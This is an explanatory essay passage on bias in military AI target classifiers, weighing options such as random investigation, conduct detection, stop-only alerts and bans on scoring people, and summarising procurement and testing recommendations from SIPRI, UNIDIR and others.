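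### Correcting the list of suspects

Investigating people at random would also help to correct the list. In the earlier example, a list of 2,000 men and 50 women was consistent with either 1% or 0.1% of women being fighters. If the army thoroughly investigated 1,000 women chosen at random, it would expect to find about ten fighters if the rate were 1% and one if it were 0.1%. That difference is usually enough to tell which rate is right and correct the scores.

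The drawback is that the army would investigate at least 990 innocent women. Bruun and Bo (2025) recognise a similar conflict in *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*. They advise using data that represent the local population, which can make mistakes less likely, but collecting such data may require more surveillance of civilians. Investigations can also fail, because members of a clandestine group have good reason to hide their membership.

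### Predicting something else

Software could instead report conduct that people can check, such as carrying a rifle or burying something in a road, rather than predict who is a combatant. Developers could film volunteers of both sexes and various ages with rifles, spades and empty hands, so they would know the correct answer for every clip. An officer could also watch the video and disagree with the software's report.

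Conduct still has to be interpreted. A perfect weapon detector would find the armed hunters in SIPRI's example, because they are carrying weapons, and an officer would still have to decide what they were doing. If the training examples showed mostly men, the detector could also learn to detect rifles more reliably when men hold them. A weapon detector could not replace a model like SKYNET, because phone records contain no comparable conduct.

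An army could instead use software only to stop attacks, for example when it detects a child or an ambulance. But SIPRI warns that a system without enough training images of people in wheelchairs may fail to detect them, and that one that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present may overlook people without phones. Officers would have to treat an alert as a reason to stop, but never treat the lack of one as permission to attack. Fighters might also learn to imitate whatever triggers an alert.

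If an army used scores only to decide whom to investigate, it would have time to correct mistakes. But an army under pressure to find targets might not keep to that limit, and analysts might interpret what they find to fit the score. The limit would be easier to enforce if the people approving attacks never saw the score and had to justify each attack with other evidence.

The simplest option is not to score people at all. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would limit autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots, because they consider judgements about human behaviour especially vulnerable to bias. This advice applied only to autonomous weapons. For software that makes recommendations to officers, SIPRI emphasises cross-checking and enough time to do it.

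A ban on scoring people would leave soldiers' own assumptions about age and sex in place. Commanders might replace a tool that could be tested with hunches that are harder to examine, though they could not judge as many people that way. An army could also evade the ban by scoring phones, cars or houses, which would have much the same effect on the people who use them.

### What institutions recommend and what states publish

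SIPRI's report on bias recommends that states build expertise in bias among the people who buy military AI, spell out what the laws of war require states to do about it, and consider bias when deciding where military AI needs limits. It also suggests training users to recognise bias and involving people who know the local culture when developers choose proxies.

A second SIPRI report, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), argues that states buying these systems must be able to test suppliers' claims independently, using their own experts or outside evaluators they trust. It recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols, and put requirements for evidence into contracts. It acknowledges that existing tests are expensive and far from comprehensive,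 and that militaries are under pressure to buy quickly. *Bytes and Battles* (Afina and Grand-Clément), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that suitable military test data are hard to find or create.

The Dutch government set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in 2023. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), calls for developers to build legal and ethical compliance into military AI from the earliest stages and in a way that supports human decisions. This fits the evidence on retraining, since an army cannot easily add reliable labels to a finished system. But the principle does not determine how large a gap between civilian men and women would be unacceptable.

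Many states have already made general promises about bias. Britain's defence ministry, for example, says in *The UK's AI Principles* that its systems must not result in unfair bias or discrimination. Goussac and Boulanin found commitments on bias in nearly every policy framework they reviewed, but the documents do not specify which kinds of bias. They also found it difficult to establish how states carry out these commitments when they buy AI.

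Britain has a platform for comparing AI models against defence benchmarks, and an American plan calls for standard contract terms on independent testing. Either could include a comparison of error rates by age and sex. No state is known to have published such a comparison for a target classifier. A government could publish false positive rates for men and women without revealing which features the model uses, even if it feared that detailed results would help fighters evade detection.
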